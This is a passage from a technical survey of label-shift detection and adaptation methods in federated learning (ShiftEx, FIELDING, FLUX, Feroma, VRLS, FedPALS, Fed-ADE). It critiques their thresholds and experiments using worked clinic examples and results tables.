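How likely a divergence of 0.022 is to arise by chance depends on the number of records. If both windows have n records, multiplying the divergence by 4n gives the G statistic, which is a standard way to test whether two sets of counts come from the same distribution. With three classes, the probability of a divergence at least this large by chance is about exp(−2n · JS). For 50 records per window this is 0.11, so the clinic can't rule out chance. For 500 records per window it is about 3 in 10 billion.

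A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need a threshold of 0.030 for 50 records and 0.003 for 500. If the server applies either value to all clients, it makes the following errors, where a missed shift means failing to notice the change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2):

| Threshold for all clients | 50 records: false alarms | 50 records: missed shifts | 500 records: false alarms | 500 records: missed shifts |
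|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 5% | 55% | under 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.003 | 74% | 4% | 5% | under 1% |

With the higher threshold, the server misses more shifts at large clients than at small ones, even though the large clients have much better evidence. With the lower threshold, small clients trigger false alarms in three out of four windows.

Even when nothing has changed, the average divergence grows with the number of classes. It is about (C − 1)/(4n) for C classes and n records per window. With 50 records per window, it is 0.010 for three classes and 0.045 for ten, twice the divergence from the real shift in the example.

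A server could avoid this by setting each client's threshold based on its number of records and classes. Such a threshold would account only for sampling noise, but a client's label mix also changes from month to month for ordinary reasons.

ShiftEx sets its thresholds during an initial training phase that it assumes is free of shifts. For the embeddings, it resamples the clients' data to estimate how large the score gets by chance. For the labels, it uses the divergence between the model's predicted labels and the earlier label distribution, but its later test compares two histograms of true labels. The model's mistakes affect only the threshold, so it may be too high or too low for the test.

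The server applies the resulting label threshold to every client. This is reasonable if all clients have windows of about the same size, but not in a federation of hospitals and small practices. A short initial phase also can't show how much flu normally varies over a year.

*Shift Happens* states that the server needs no access to labels. But each histogram reveals the exact label proportions that the attacks described earlier are designed to infer from model updates. The paper proposes protecting the histograms with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the server's processor whose contents the operator cannot read. Adding noise to the histograms instead would hide real shifts at small clients.

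### What ShiftEx does after an alarm

The server groups the flagged clients by their embeddings. If clients with similar embeddings trained an existing model, the group continues training it; otherwise, the group starts a new one. Groups below a minimum size only adjust a model locally.

The label histograms have a smaller role. Within each group, the server uses them to choose clients whose combined labels are balanced, so that no class dominates training. This protects rare classes, but it doesn't fit the model to a client's new label mix. If flu has risen to 60% at a clinic, a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without flu would give a feverish patient there a 0.80 chance of flu instead of 0.86.

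The experiments used 200 simulated clients, or 50 for satellite images, over four or five windows after the initial one. Three of the five datasets included changes in label proportions. On these, the methods reached the following peak accuracy in the last window:

| Method | Satellite images | Handwritten characters | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | 37.0% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| FIELDING | 48.3% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
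| FedDrift | 54.1% | 60.5% | 64.1% |
| ShiftEx | 66.1% | 66.4% | 69.0% |

FedProx is a version of FedAvg that keeps local models closer to the global one. FIELDING groups clients by their labels. *Shift Happens* describes FIELDING as unable to adapt its groups when clients' data change, although adapting them is the method's main purpose. The figures in the FIELDING row may therefore understate what it can do.

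ShiftEx clearly did best, but the results don't show how well it detects label shifts. Both the inputs and the label proportions changed in these tests, and either change could have triggered the alarms. *Shift Happens* reports how far accuracy fell after each change, how many rounds it took to recover and how high it rose, but not how many alarms were correct.

The design would have made this easy to check. In each window of the simulated shifts, half of the clients kept their old distribution and half received a new one, so the researchers knew which clients should have raised an alarm. On CIFAR-10 images with added weather effects, ShiftEx ended up with only two models, which the researchers attribute to a relatively stable environment with few major shifts. The result could also mean that ShiftEx missed shifts, or that one model worked well for several kinds of weather. Counting correct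 and false alarms would have shown which explanation is right.

### FIELDING: moving clients between groups

Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2024), in *FIELDING*, describe a method that needs only label proportions. Each client sends its label mix to the server when it registers, and again whenever it detects a change. All clients do this, including those not chosen for training. The server then proceeds in three steps:

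1. It moves each client that reported a change to the group whose average label mix is closest, using the distance that Zhao and colleagues used for skew.
2. It recalculates the average mix of every group, called the group's centre.
3. If any centre has moved by more than a third of the average distance between centres, it discards the groups and sorts all clients again.

After a full regrouping, each new group's model starts as the average of its members' old models.

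The threshold applies to groups, and the paper describes no statistical test that separates a real change at an individual client from sampling noise. If any change in the proportions counts, a client with 50 new records in each window will report a change almost every time. At a clinic with 70% colds, 20% flu and 10% measles, the distance between two such windows averages about 0.18 even when the underlying proportions stay the same. With 500 records per window, it averages 0.06.

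This may do little harm, because a client near the middle of its group stays in that group despite some noise, and random errors mostly cancel out in the centre of a large group. But a change that affects every client moves the centres. Suppose the average distance between centres is 0.9, which gives a threshold of 0.3. If flu rises by 20 percentage points at every clinic and colds fall by the same amount, every centre moves by 0.4 and the server regroups all clients, even though the clinics differ from one another as much as before.

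Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues chose one third because it gave the highest final accuracy among five settings on satellite images. When the server regrouped clients after every change, accuracy occasionally dropped suddenly. Accuracy was lowest when the server waited until a centre had moved by two thirds of the average distance. The researchers say the best setting may differ between tasks and suggest trying several early in training.

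The FIELDING experiments were larger than those for FedDrift, with 212 to 5,078 clients. Three datasets had real changes over time: satellite images from 302 zones of the world and two collections of video from cars. Compared with a single global model, FIELDING raised final accuracy by 5.9% on the satellite images and by 1.9% and 3.4% on the videos. On a fourth dataset, the researchers randomly divided each client's labels into ten sets and introduced one set at a time. The gain there was 17.9% to 26.1% over the last 100 rounds.

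A control experiment suggests that little of FIELDING's accuracy gain comes from detecting change. FIELDING improved accuracy by 5.9% when clients' satellite images arrived gradually, and by 9.2% when every client had all its images from the start and nothing changed over time. Grouping clients with similar labels evidently helps with ordinary label skew. The control doesn't fully separate this benefit from that of detecting change, because clients in the control also had more data to train on.

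Clients in the same group still had very different label mixes. After 500 rounds on the satellite images, the average distance between two clients' label mixes was 1.62 within a group and 1.78 across all clients, out of a possible 2. Two members of a group therefore shared about 19% of their label mix on average, compared with 11% for any two clients.

Label counts also can't distinguish a change in the patients from a change in how a clinic labels them. In a test with video images where half of the clients swapped two of their labels at certain points, FIELDING did no better than a single global model when it grouped clients by label proportions. It kept its accuracy only when it grouped them by their gradients, which reflect how inputs are paired with labels. Obtaining gradients from every client takes substantial resources, and in the first 200 rounds of training on satellite images, grouping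 by gradients produced groups as mixed as the whole federation.

### FLUX: a fuller description of each client

*FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) summarizes each client's data in a descriptor that covers both labels and inputs. A shared network turns each of the client's examples into an embedding, which the client reduces to ten numbers. The client then calculates the mean and spread of each of these ten numbers, over all its examples and for each class. With ten classes, the descriptor contains 220 numbers.

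The server groups clients whose descriptors lie close together. It estimates the distance threshold for grouping from the distances between neighbouring descriptors, so nobody has to specify the number of groups. A client with no near neighbours gets its own group.

This kind of descriptor could help identify the type of change. For example, suppose patients with colds at a clinic have an average temperature of 37.5 °C and patients with flu average 39.0 °C. If 20% of the patients have flu and the rest have colds, the overall average is 37.8 °C.

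| | Colds | Flu | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.5 °C | 39.0 °C | 37.8 °C |
| Flu rises to 60% | 37.5 °C | 39.0 °C | 38.4 °C |
| Thermometer reads 0.5 °C too high | 38.0 °C | 39.5 °C | 38.3 °C |

The two changes produce almost the same overall average, but a faulty thermometer raises the average for each disease, while a pure label shift leaves it unchanged.

The server can use the same arithmetic to work out a client's label mix. If the average temperature is 37.5 °C without flu, 39.0 °C with flu and 37.8 °C overall, the share of flu must be 0.3/1.5 = 20%. With ten classes and ten numbers per example, the server can usually solve for all the proportions unless the client adds noise. Fenoglio and colleagues say clients can add noise for differential privacy without lowering FLUX's accuracy.

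FLUX groups the clients once and does not use its descriptors to detect change. Fenoglio and colleagues list changes over time as a limitation. They suggest repeating the grouping whenever some clients' data have changed, which requires another method to detect the change first.

The FLUX tests covered eight levels of difference between clients, from none to extreme, and four kinds of difference, including label skew. Averaged over all of them, FLUX reached 92.5% accuracy on MNIST when each test client could use its own group's model, compared with 80.9% for FedAvg. When given the true number of groups, FLUX reached 95.8%. APFL, which trains a personal model for each client, reached 95.5% without grouping clients.

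### Feroma: matching without a decision

Feroma, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the same kind of descriptor as its client profile and repeats the comparison in every round. If D_j is the distance from a client's current profile to client j's profile in the previous round, client j's model gets the weight

w_j = exp(−D_j) / Σᵢ exp(−Dᵢ)

The server can discard weights below a threshold τ and rescale the rest to add up to 1. If several weights remain, the client gets the weighted average of their models. If only one remains, it gets the model with that weight. If no profile is similar enough, it gets the average of all models.

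Feroma uses this threshold only to select models, not to test whether a client has changed, so it reports no shifts and therefore raises no false alarms.

The effect of a fixed τ also depends on the number of clients. Suppose clients form two equally large groups, and profiles are identical within each group and very far apart between them. Each member of a client's own group gets a weight of 0.2 if there are ten clients, but 0.02 if there are 100. A τ of 0.05 would keep the models from a client's own group in the small federation but discard every model in the large one. Clients in the large federation would then fall back on the average of both groups unless the operator lowered τ.

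Li and colleagues varied both the difference between clients and the frequency of changes over time. In a test on MNIST that combined several kinds of difference, they used three levels of each, over 20 rounds:

| Difference between clients | Changes in 20 rounds | FedAvg | FedDrift | Feroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 72.1% | 58.8% | 90.6% |
| Low | 10 | 76.5% | 63.1% | 91.4% |
| Low | 20 | 79.3% | 58.4% | 92.1% |
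| Medium | 5 | 71.5% | 58.1% | 90.0% |
| Medium | 10 | 73.6% | 60.8% | 90.6% |
| Medium | 20 | 75.8% | 56.6% | 91.0% |
| High | 5 | 63.5% | 52.3% | 90.2% |
| High | 10 | 65.1% | 52.7% | 89.8% |
| High | 20 | 68.6% | 52.5% | 90.8% |

Larger differences between clients hurt FedAvg, but more frequent changes helped it at every level. A likely reason is that a client whose data change often trains on many distributions in turn, which makes the federation's models more alike. Frequent change in this test may work partly like shuffling the data, which is very different from one lasting change at one clinic.

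FedDrift did worse than FedAvg in every row, although it is the only one of the three methods that tries to detect changes. The test conditions, rather than its detector, may be the reason. Jothimurugesan and colleagues trained their models for 100 rounds between changes in the synthetic tests, while here the data changed every one to four rounds. Labels were also unavailable when models were assigned, and FedDrift needs them to find the model with the lowest loss.

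The effect of missing labels can be large. In experiments by Fenoglio and colleagues, where nothing changed over time, FedDrift scored 91.1% on MNIST when test clients could use their own group's model and 65.1% when they could not. FedDrift's low scores in Feroma's test may therefore largely reflect the choice of the wrong model at the end, and they are weak evidence of whether it detected the changes.

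### What the experiments can show about detection

To test whether a method can tell a shift from ordinary heterogeneity, an experiment needs to vary the two separately. It should include clients that differ from the others from the start and never change, and clients that start out like the others and then change. It should also report how many of the first kind the method wrongly flags and how many of the second kind it misses. None of the five evaluations does all of this.

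| Method | Differences between clients | Changes over time | Detection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedDrift, synthetic data | None at the start | Abrupt, at different times for different clients | A few examples, no rates |
| FedDrift, satellite images | Real regions | Gradual | Not measurable, since nobody knows the true times of change |
| ShiftEx | Vary with the dataset | Abrupt in some datasets, smoother in others | Not reported |
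| FIELDING | Real, with a test of milder skew | Real and simulated, plus one run without change | Not reported |
| FLUX | Eight levels | None | Does not detect changes |
| Feroma | Three levels | Three frequencies | Does not detect changes |

FedDrift's synthetic tests come closest to measuring detection, but they also make it easiest, because all clients start with the same distribution and any later difference between them is a shift. When Chen, Wang and colleagues gave clients different label mixes from the start, FedDrift kept separate models for clients with the same labelling rule (see the previous section).

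Feroma's test on MNIST has the most suitable design because it varies differences between clients and changes over time in combination. To measure false alarms, it would also need a method that raises alarms and a condition with no changes over time, where every alarm would be false. The level of difference between clients probably also determines how far a client's data move when they change, which would mean the two factors are not fully independent.

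Of the methods in this section, ShiftEx tests most directly for label shift over time, and its simulations already include equal numbers of changed and unchanged clients. Based on the calculation for 50 and 500 records, its fixed threshold should fail. Running ShiftEx on Feroma's grid, with clients of different sizes and only the label proportions changing, would test that prediction.

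## Detecting label shift without labels: from the 2018 estimators to federated use

A clinic that uses a model to diagnose patients may not learn the true diagnoses (the labels) for weeks, if ever, but it can count the model's predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* gives the example of a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. One week in January, the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Something has changed, but the true rate may not be 5%, because the model makes mistakes and was trained on data in which pneumonia was rare.

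### From predictions to prevalence

The method proposed in that paper, black-box shift estimation, corrects the predictions for the model's known mistakes:

1. On labelled data kept out of training, count how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class. These rates form the confusion matrix C.
2. On the new, unlabelled data, record the share of each prediction, q(ŷ).
3. Find the label mix q(y) that would produce these shares:

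q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ C_ij · q(y = j)

There is one equation for each class, and inverting the matrix solves them all at once: q(y) = C⁻¹ q(ŷ).

Suppose a model predicts flu for 90% of patients who have it and for 20% of those who don't. It now predicts flu for 48% of all patients. If the prevalence is π, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.48, so π = 0.28 / 0.7 = 40%.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- P(x | y) stays fixed, so the error rates from the old data still apply.
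- Every class in the new data also occurs in the labelled data.
- The matrix has an inverse. With two classes, this only means that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ.

The model itself can be inaccurate or biased. Epidemiologists described a forerunner of the method in 1966, in work on screening tests. But a poor model makes the estimate less precise, because the last step divides by the gap between the two rates. At a prevalence of 40%, the standard error of the estimate is:

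| Unlabelled records | If true labels were available | Rates 0.9 and 0.2 | Rates 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 10.1 points | 35.3 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 3.5 points |

These figures assume the clinic knows the model's error rates exactly. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the first model predicted flu for only 15% of patients, the estimated prevalence would be −7%, which means chance played a part or an assumption is wrong.

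### A new camera can look like an outbreak

Suppose the clinic replaces its thermal camera with one that raises the model's false-positive rate to 0.3. The share of patients with flu stays at 30%, but the share predicted positive rises to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 48%.

| | True prevalence | False-positive rate | Positive predictions | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 0.2 | 41% | 30% |
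| Outbreak | 40% | 0.2 | 48% | 40% |
| New camera | 30% | 0.3 | 48% | 40% |

The method can report a label shift when a different kind of shift has occurred. The 2018 paper proves that a change in the distribution of predictions means the data have changed in some way, and it presents the test's occasional ability to detect other kinds of shift as a benefit. This is a weakness for a clinic that needs to know which kind has occurred.

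An appendix to the paper suggests that the clinic reweight its old labelled data to the estimated label mix and compare the reweighted inputs with the new ones. If only the label mix has changed, their distributions should match.

The comparison needs more detail than yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the model gives low, medium and high scores, and predicts flu for medium and high. Of the patients with flu, 10% score low, 30% medium and 60% high. Of those without flu, 80% score low, 15% medium and 5% high. The new camera moves a tenth of all patients without flu from low to medium.

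| Score | Outbreak | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52% | 52% |
| Medium | 21% | 26.5% |
| High | 27% | 21.5% |

With thousands of patients, the clinic could tell an outbreak from the effect of the new camera. With 50, it would expect 13.5 high scores in an outbreak and 10.8 with the new camera, a difference too small to show which had occurred.

Some feature shifts would pass the check no matter how much data was available. If the new camera made one in seven patients without flu look exactly like flu patients, the false-positive rate would again be 0.3 (6/7 × 0.2 + 1/7 × 0.9), and the inputs would have exactly the same distribution as at 40% prevalence. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that several assumptions can fit the same observations but call for different responses. In this example, the right response could be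 to prepare for an outbreak or to recalibrate the camera.

### Likelihood estimates and early shift tests

An alternative from 2002 uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. For example, a model trained on patients half of whom had flu might give a feverish patient a 0.8 chance of flu and anyone else 0.2. If 56% of new patients have a fever, the average predicted probability is 53.6%. The method treats this as the new prevalence, recalculates every patient's probability with Bayes' rule and averages again, which gives 55.9%. With repetition, the estimate converges to 60%, the prevalence that best explains the data.

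In general, the method looks for the ratios w_y, each the new share of a class divided by its old share, that maximise the average over the new records of

log Σ_y f_y(x) · w_y

where f_y(x) is the model's probability for class y. This works reliably only if the model is calibrated, so that about 80% of the patients it gives a 0.8 chance of flu really have flu. Neural networks tend not to be. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* found that the method did worse than black-box shift estimation with a network's raw probabilities, but better after a correction fitted on labelled data.

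Garg and colleagues found that the mean squared error of the likelihood estimate could be 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. They trace the difference to information that the confusion matrix discards, since it treats a 51% and a 99% chance of flu alike. The likelihood method still needs a fixed P(x | y). With the three scores above, it would estimate 36% flu after the camera change, which is closer to the true 30% but still a false alarm.

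Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared tests that only ask whether the data have changed. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 10 and 10,000 unlabelled images. Overall, the best test compared the predicted probabilities for each class before and after the change, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing several classes. It detected the following shares of the simulated shifts:

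| Unlabelled images | All kinds of shift | Part of one class removed | Strongly rotated, moved or zoomed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 30% |
| 100 | 47% | 7% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 70% | 100% |

The pure label shift was among the hardest to detect, but it was also small. Removing one of ten classes entirely gives a distance of 0.2 on the scale that Zhao and colleagues used for skew, and some of the tests removed only a tenth of the class. The low detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to detect a complete change in a client's label mix.

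The tests also detected a shift in MNIST's own test set, where the sixes look slightly different from those in the training set. The difference was real but did not harm the classifier.

### Whose confusion matrix?

The first difficulty in a federation is obtaining the error rates. Brunner and Montuoro point out that most shift detectors need data from before and after the shift. Only the client has its data, so it has to run the test itself, using error rates it measures or gets from the server.

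The server's rates may not match the client's. Suppose a clinic has always used the camera and has a false-positive rate of 0.3, but the server's matrix uses 0.2. If 30% of the clinic's patients have flu every month, its estimate will be 40% every month. The clinic will look unusual compared with other clinics, but its estimates will correctly show no change over time. If flu rises to 40%, the estimate rises to 48.6%. A wrong matrix therefore harms comparisons between clients more than comparisons over time.

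A clinic can avoid this bias by measuring its own rates, but it then needs enough labelled patients of every class, which many clients often lack under label skew. A true-positive rate of 0.9 estimated from only ten flu patients has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. If the clinic has never had a measles patient, it can't measure how the model classifies measles, and the method will count later measles patients as belonging to other classes.

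The error rates also change with every new global model. In the earlier example, the model recognised 90% of colds and 50% of flu cases in one round, and 92% and 30% in the next. At a clinic where 80% of patients have flu, the share predicted to have flu would fall from 42% to 25.6%. If the clinic still used the first round's error rates, it would conclude that flu had fallen from 80% to 39%, although none of its data had changed.

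The remedy is to keep one fixed model for estimation. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), which deals with data streams outside federated learning, uses the initial model. It also warns that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify slight errors in the matrix. Skewed training increases this amplification. In the example, it shrinks the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates from 0.40 to 0.22, so an error in the share of positive predictions is multiplied by 4.5 instead of 2.5.

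Some methods skip the estimate and adapt the model directly to unlabelled data, for example by training it to make more confident predictions. Fenoglio and colleagues note that this can make a model confidently wrong after a concept shift. Related methods that compare unlabelled examples with one another may collapse on small or imbalanced batches, which are common in federated learning.

### VRLS: estimating the ratios at each client

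Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, adapt the likelihood method to a federation in which each client has labelled training data and unlabelled test data with a different label mix. Their method, VRLS, has three stages:

1. Each client trains a local model with a penalty for overconfident predictions, which should improve calibration. It then estimates the ratio of test share to training share for each class.
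2. The clients share this information, and the estimated test mixes of all K clients are added up.
3. The clients train a global model together. At client k, each training example of class y gets the weight

r_k(y) = Σⱼ (test share of y at client j) / (training share of y at client k)

Suppose flu makes up 10% of the training data and 40% of the test data at clinic A, and 60% of the training data and 50% of the test data at clinic B. Across the two clinics, the test shares add up to 0.9 for flu and 1.1 for no flu.

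| | Weight for flu | Weight for no flu | Flu's share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 9 | 1.22 | 45% |
| Clinic B | 1.5 | 2.75 | 45% |

Both clinics now train towards the average test mix. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2020) had already used such weights. Clients weighted each example by the target share of its class divided by the local share, but the server had to know the target mix, which VRLS estimates from unlabelled data.

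With five clients, Wu and colleagues averaged accuracy over three runs and compared VRLS with the same weighting computed from the true ratios. With 100 and 200 clients, they ran each test once, using five random clients in each iteration.

| Data | Clients | FedAvg | VRLS | True ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 54.7% | 75.2% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 45.2% | 56.4% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 39.2% | 53.5% | – |
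| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 59.4% | 62.2% | – |

VRLS also needed a third as many training iterations as FedAvg on Fashion-MNIST. However, its weights both adapt the model to the test label mix and remove the label skew between clients. None of the federated methods it was compared with reweights examples by class, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from estimating the shift. A run that weighted every client towards an even label mix, without using the test data, would have separated the two effects.

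The error bound for the ratios shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled records, but it is inversely proportional to the share of the rarest class in training. If a client has no training examples of a class, that share is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee and calculating the class's weight would require dividing by zero. If a class is rare but present, its weight can be very large, so a few examples can dominate training.

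Wu and colleagues also tested the estimator on a single client after slightly blurring its test images or changing their brightness, much as a new camera might. VRLS remained more accurate than the older likelihood methods. The label mix also changed in these tests, so they don't show whether VRLS would estimate a label shift when only the images have changed. The researchers list relaxing the assumption of a fixed P(x | y) as future work.

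### FedPALS: when the label mix at the place of use is known

Sometimes nobody has to detect a deployment label shift, because the place of use already has label statistics. A new shop may know its sales in each product category without having recorded anything about its customers. Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson (2025), in *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning*, use such statistics to change how the server averages client models. In their method, FedPALS, the server knows the target mix T and every client's label mix Sᵢ, and chooses weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

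‖ T − Σᵢ αᵢ Sᵢ ‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ² / nᵢ

The first term brings the combined label mix close to the target. The second term spreads the weight over enough examples; nᵢ is the number of examples at client i. With a very large λ, the method becomes FedAvg.

FedAvg weights clinics by their number of patients, so clinics A (300 patients, 10% with flu) and B (100 patients, 60% with flu) give a combined flu rate of 22.5%. If the model is meant for a practice with 50% flu, weights of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B match that rate exactly. However, the model then depends mostly on B's 100 patients, and the effective sample size, 1 / Σᵢ (αᵢ² / nᵢ), falls from 400 to 153. No weights can match a village practice with 5% flu, because every mixture of the two clinics has at least 10%, and the closest match gives A all the weight.

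In tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Listo Zec and colleagues used one client's label mix as the target and trained on the other clients. For PACS, a set of pictures in several artistic styles, they used three training clients that each lacked one of the labels. For comparison, they trained FedAvg on clients whose label mixes matched the target.

| Data and split | FedAvg | FedPALS | FedAvg with matching clients |
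|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, three labels per client | 67.1% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, three labels per client | 44.0% | 65.6% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, two labels per client | 46.7% | 72.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet parameter 0.1 | 40.8% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| PACS | 73.4% | 86.0% | 90.5% |

The gains are large, though results varied widely between runs. With two CIFAR-10 labels per client, FedPALS had a standard deviation of 17 points. The researchers also chose λ and the stopping point using validation data with the target's label mix, which a new shop without labelled records would not have.

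On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife camera pictures, FedPALS learned faster than FedAvg at first but ended about level with it. Listo Zec and colleagues suggest that P(x | y) may differ between camera locations. They also note that many species have few pictures, so giving some clients less weight can mean losing scarce examples. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

If the place where the model will be used has unlabelled records but no statistics, an estimator could supply the target mix, though its errors would affect the weights. In the camera example, the estimate of 40% flu would give clinic B a weight of 0.6, whereas the true prevalence of 30% would give it 0.4.

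### Fed-ADE: adapting faster when the data change

*Fed-ADE* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2026) studies clients that receive a model trained on the server's labelled data and then see only unlabelled records. The server measures the model's confusion matrix on its own data and sends it to the clients. Each client estimates its current label mix with black-box shift estimation, and trains on the loss for each class in the original labelled data, weighted by the estimated shares. The clients share some of the network's layers and keep the others local.

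The new part is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A client measures how much its data have changed since the last time step with two signals:

- S₁ = 1 − cos(q_now, q_before), where q is the average of the model's predicted probabilities.
- S₂ = ½ · (1 − cos(z_now, z_before)), where z is the average of the features that the shared layers produce, scaled to equal length for each record.

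The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The client averages the two signals to get S, and sets the learning rate to

η = η_min + (η_max − η_min) · S

If the average probabilities at a clinic go from 70% colds, 20% flu and 10% measles to 50%, 30% and 20%, S₁ is only 0.05. With the settings for images, the rate can range from 5 to 100 millionths, and it would rise from 5 to about 10 if S₂ were also 0.05. The rate comes close to its maximum only if the predictions and features change almost completely.

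The tests had 100 clients and 100 time steps, with label mixes that changed along four schedules: linear, sine, square and random. On CIFAR-10, Fed-ADE reached the following accuracy with different ways of measuring change:

| Measure | Linear | Sine | Square | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| Bayesian change-point detection | 71.5% | 70.8% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
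| Wasserstein distance | 70.8% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 63.2% | 62.4% | 61.1% | 61.4% |

Park and colleagues explain that the Wasserstein distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence become unstable when a class has a probability near zero, and that change-point detection is too sensitive to brief fluctuations. But the comparison evaluates the adapted model's accuracy, not how well each measure detects a shift. Because the measures have different scales, they lead to different learning rates, and a good detector could rank last only because its output made the rate too high.

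Adjusting the rate helped only a little. With a fixed rate in the middle of the range, accuracy under the linear schedule was 70.8%. Under the square schedule, a fixed low rate reached 72.8% and Fed-ADE 72.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs, although Park and colleagues state that Fed-ADE did best in every setting.

In separate tests with feature shifts, where images became more or less corrupted over time, the adjustable rate beat the fixed middle rate by only half a percentage point under the linear schedule (64.4% against 63.9%). One likely reason is that clients train on the original labelled images throughout. The new images affect only the estimated label mix and the learning rate, and the estimate is unreliable here because corruption changes the model's error rates.

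All clients start with the same label mix, as in FedDrift's synthetic tests, so the experiments don't test whether a client can distinguish a change in its label mix from a mix that was always unusual.

### Concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs

Suppose a clinic used to diagnose flu by symptoms and now requires a positive laboratory test. The same patients come in with the same temperatures, but some get a different label. This changes P(y | x) but not P(x). A fixed model's predictions also stay the same, because they depend only on the inputs.

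A test that uses only inputs cannot detect a change that leaves the input distribution the same, because it will raise an alarm equally often before and after the change. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag a clinic's new diagnostic rule 5% of the time, however many patients the clinic has.

In Feroma, Li and colleagues match clients to models by comparing summaries of their data. When a client has no labels, its summary covers only the inputs, and they acknowledge that P(y | x) can't be approximated at that stage. Two clinics with identical patients but different diagnostic rules would therefore get the same model, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

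A client without labels can't rule out concept shift. Even if its inputs look unchanged, the diagnostic rule may be different. If the inputs have changed, the cause could be label shift, feature shift or a combination that includes concept shift.

A random sample of confirmed diagnoses would help distinguish pure label shift from other changes. Pure label shift leaves the earlier fever model's accuracy at 80%, so if accuracy on the sample falls to 70%, something else has changed. Detecting such a fall with 80% probability, at a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 140 labelled patients. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.2 to 0.3, as with the new camera, also takes about 140 patients, all known not to have flu.

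Rabanser and colleagues needed far fewer labels because they chose which records to label. They trained a second model to tell old inputs from new ones and checked the first model's accuracy on the records that looked most clearly new. This helps when the inputs have changed, but after a pure concept shift no record looks newer than any other. A practice with 50 patients a month would then have to confirm every diagnosis for almost three months, and its flu rate could change several times in that period.
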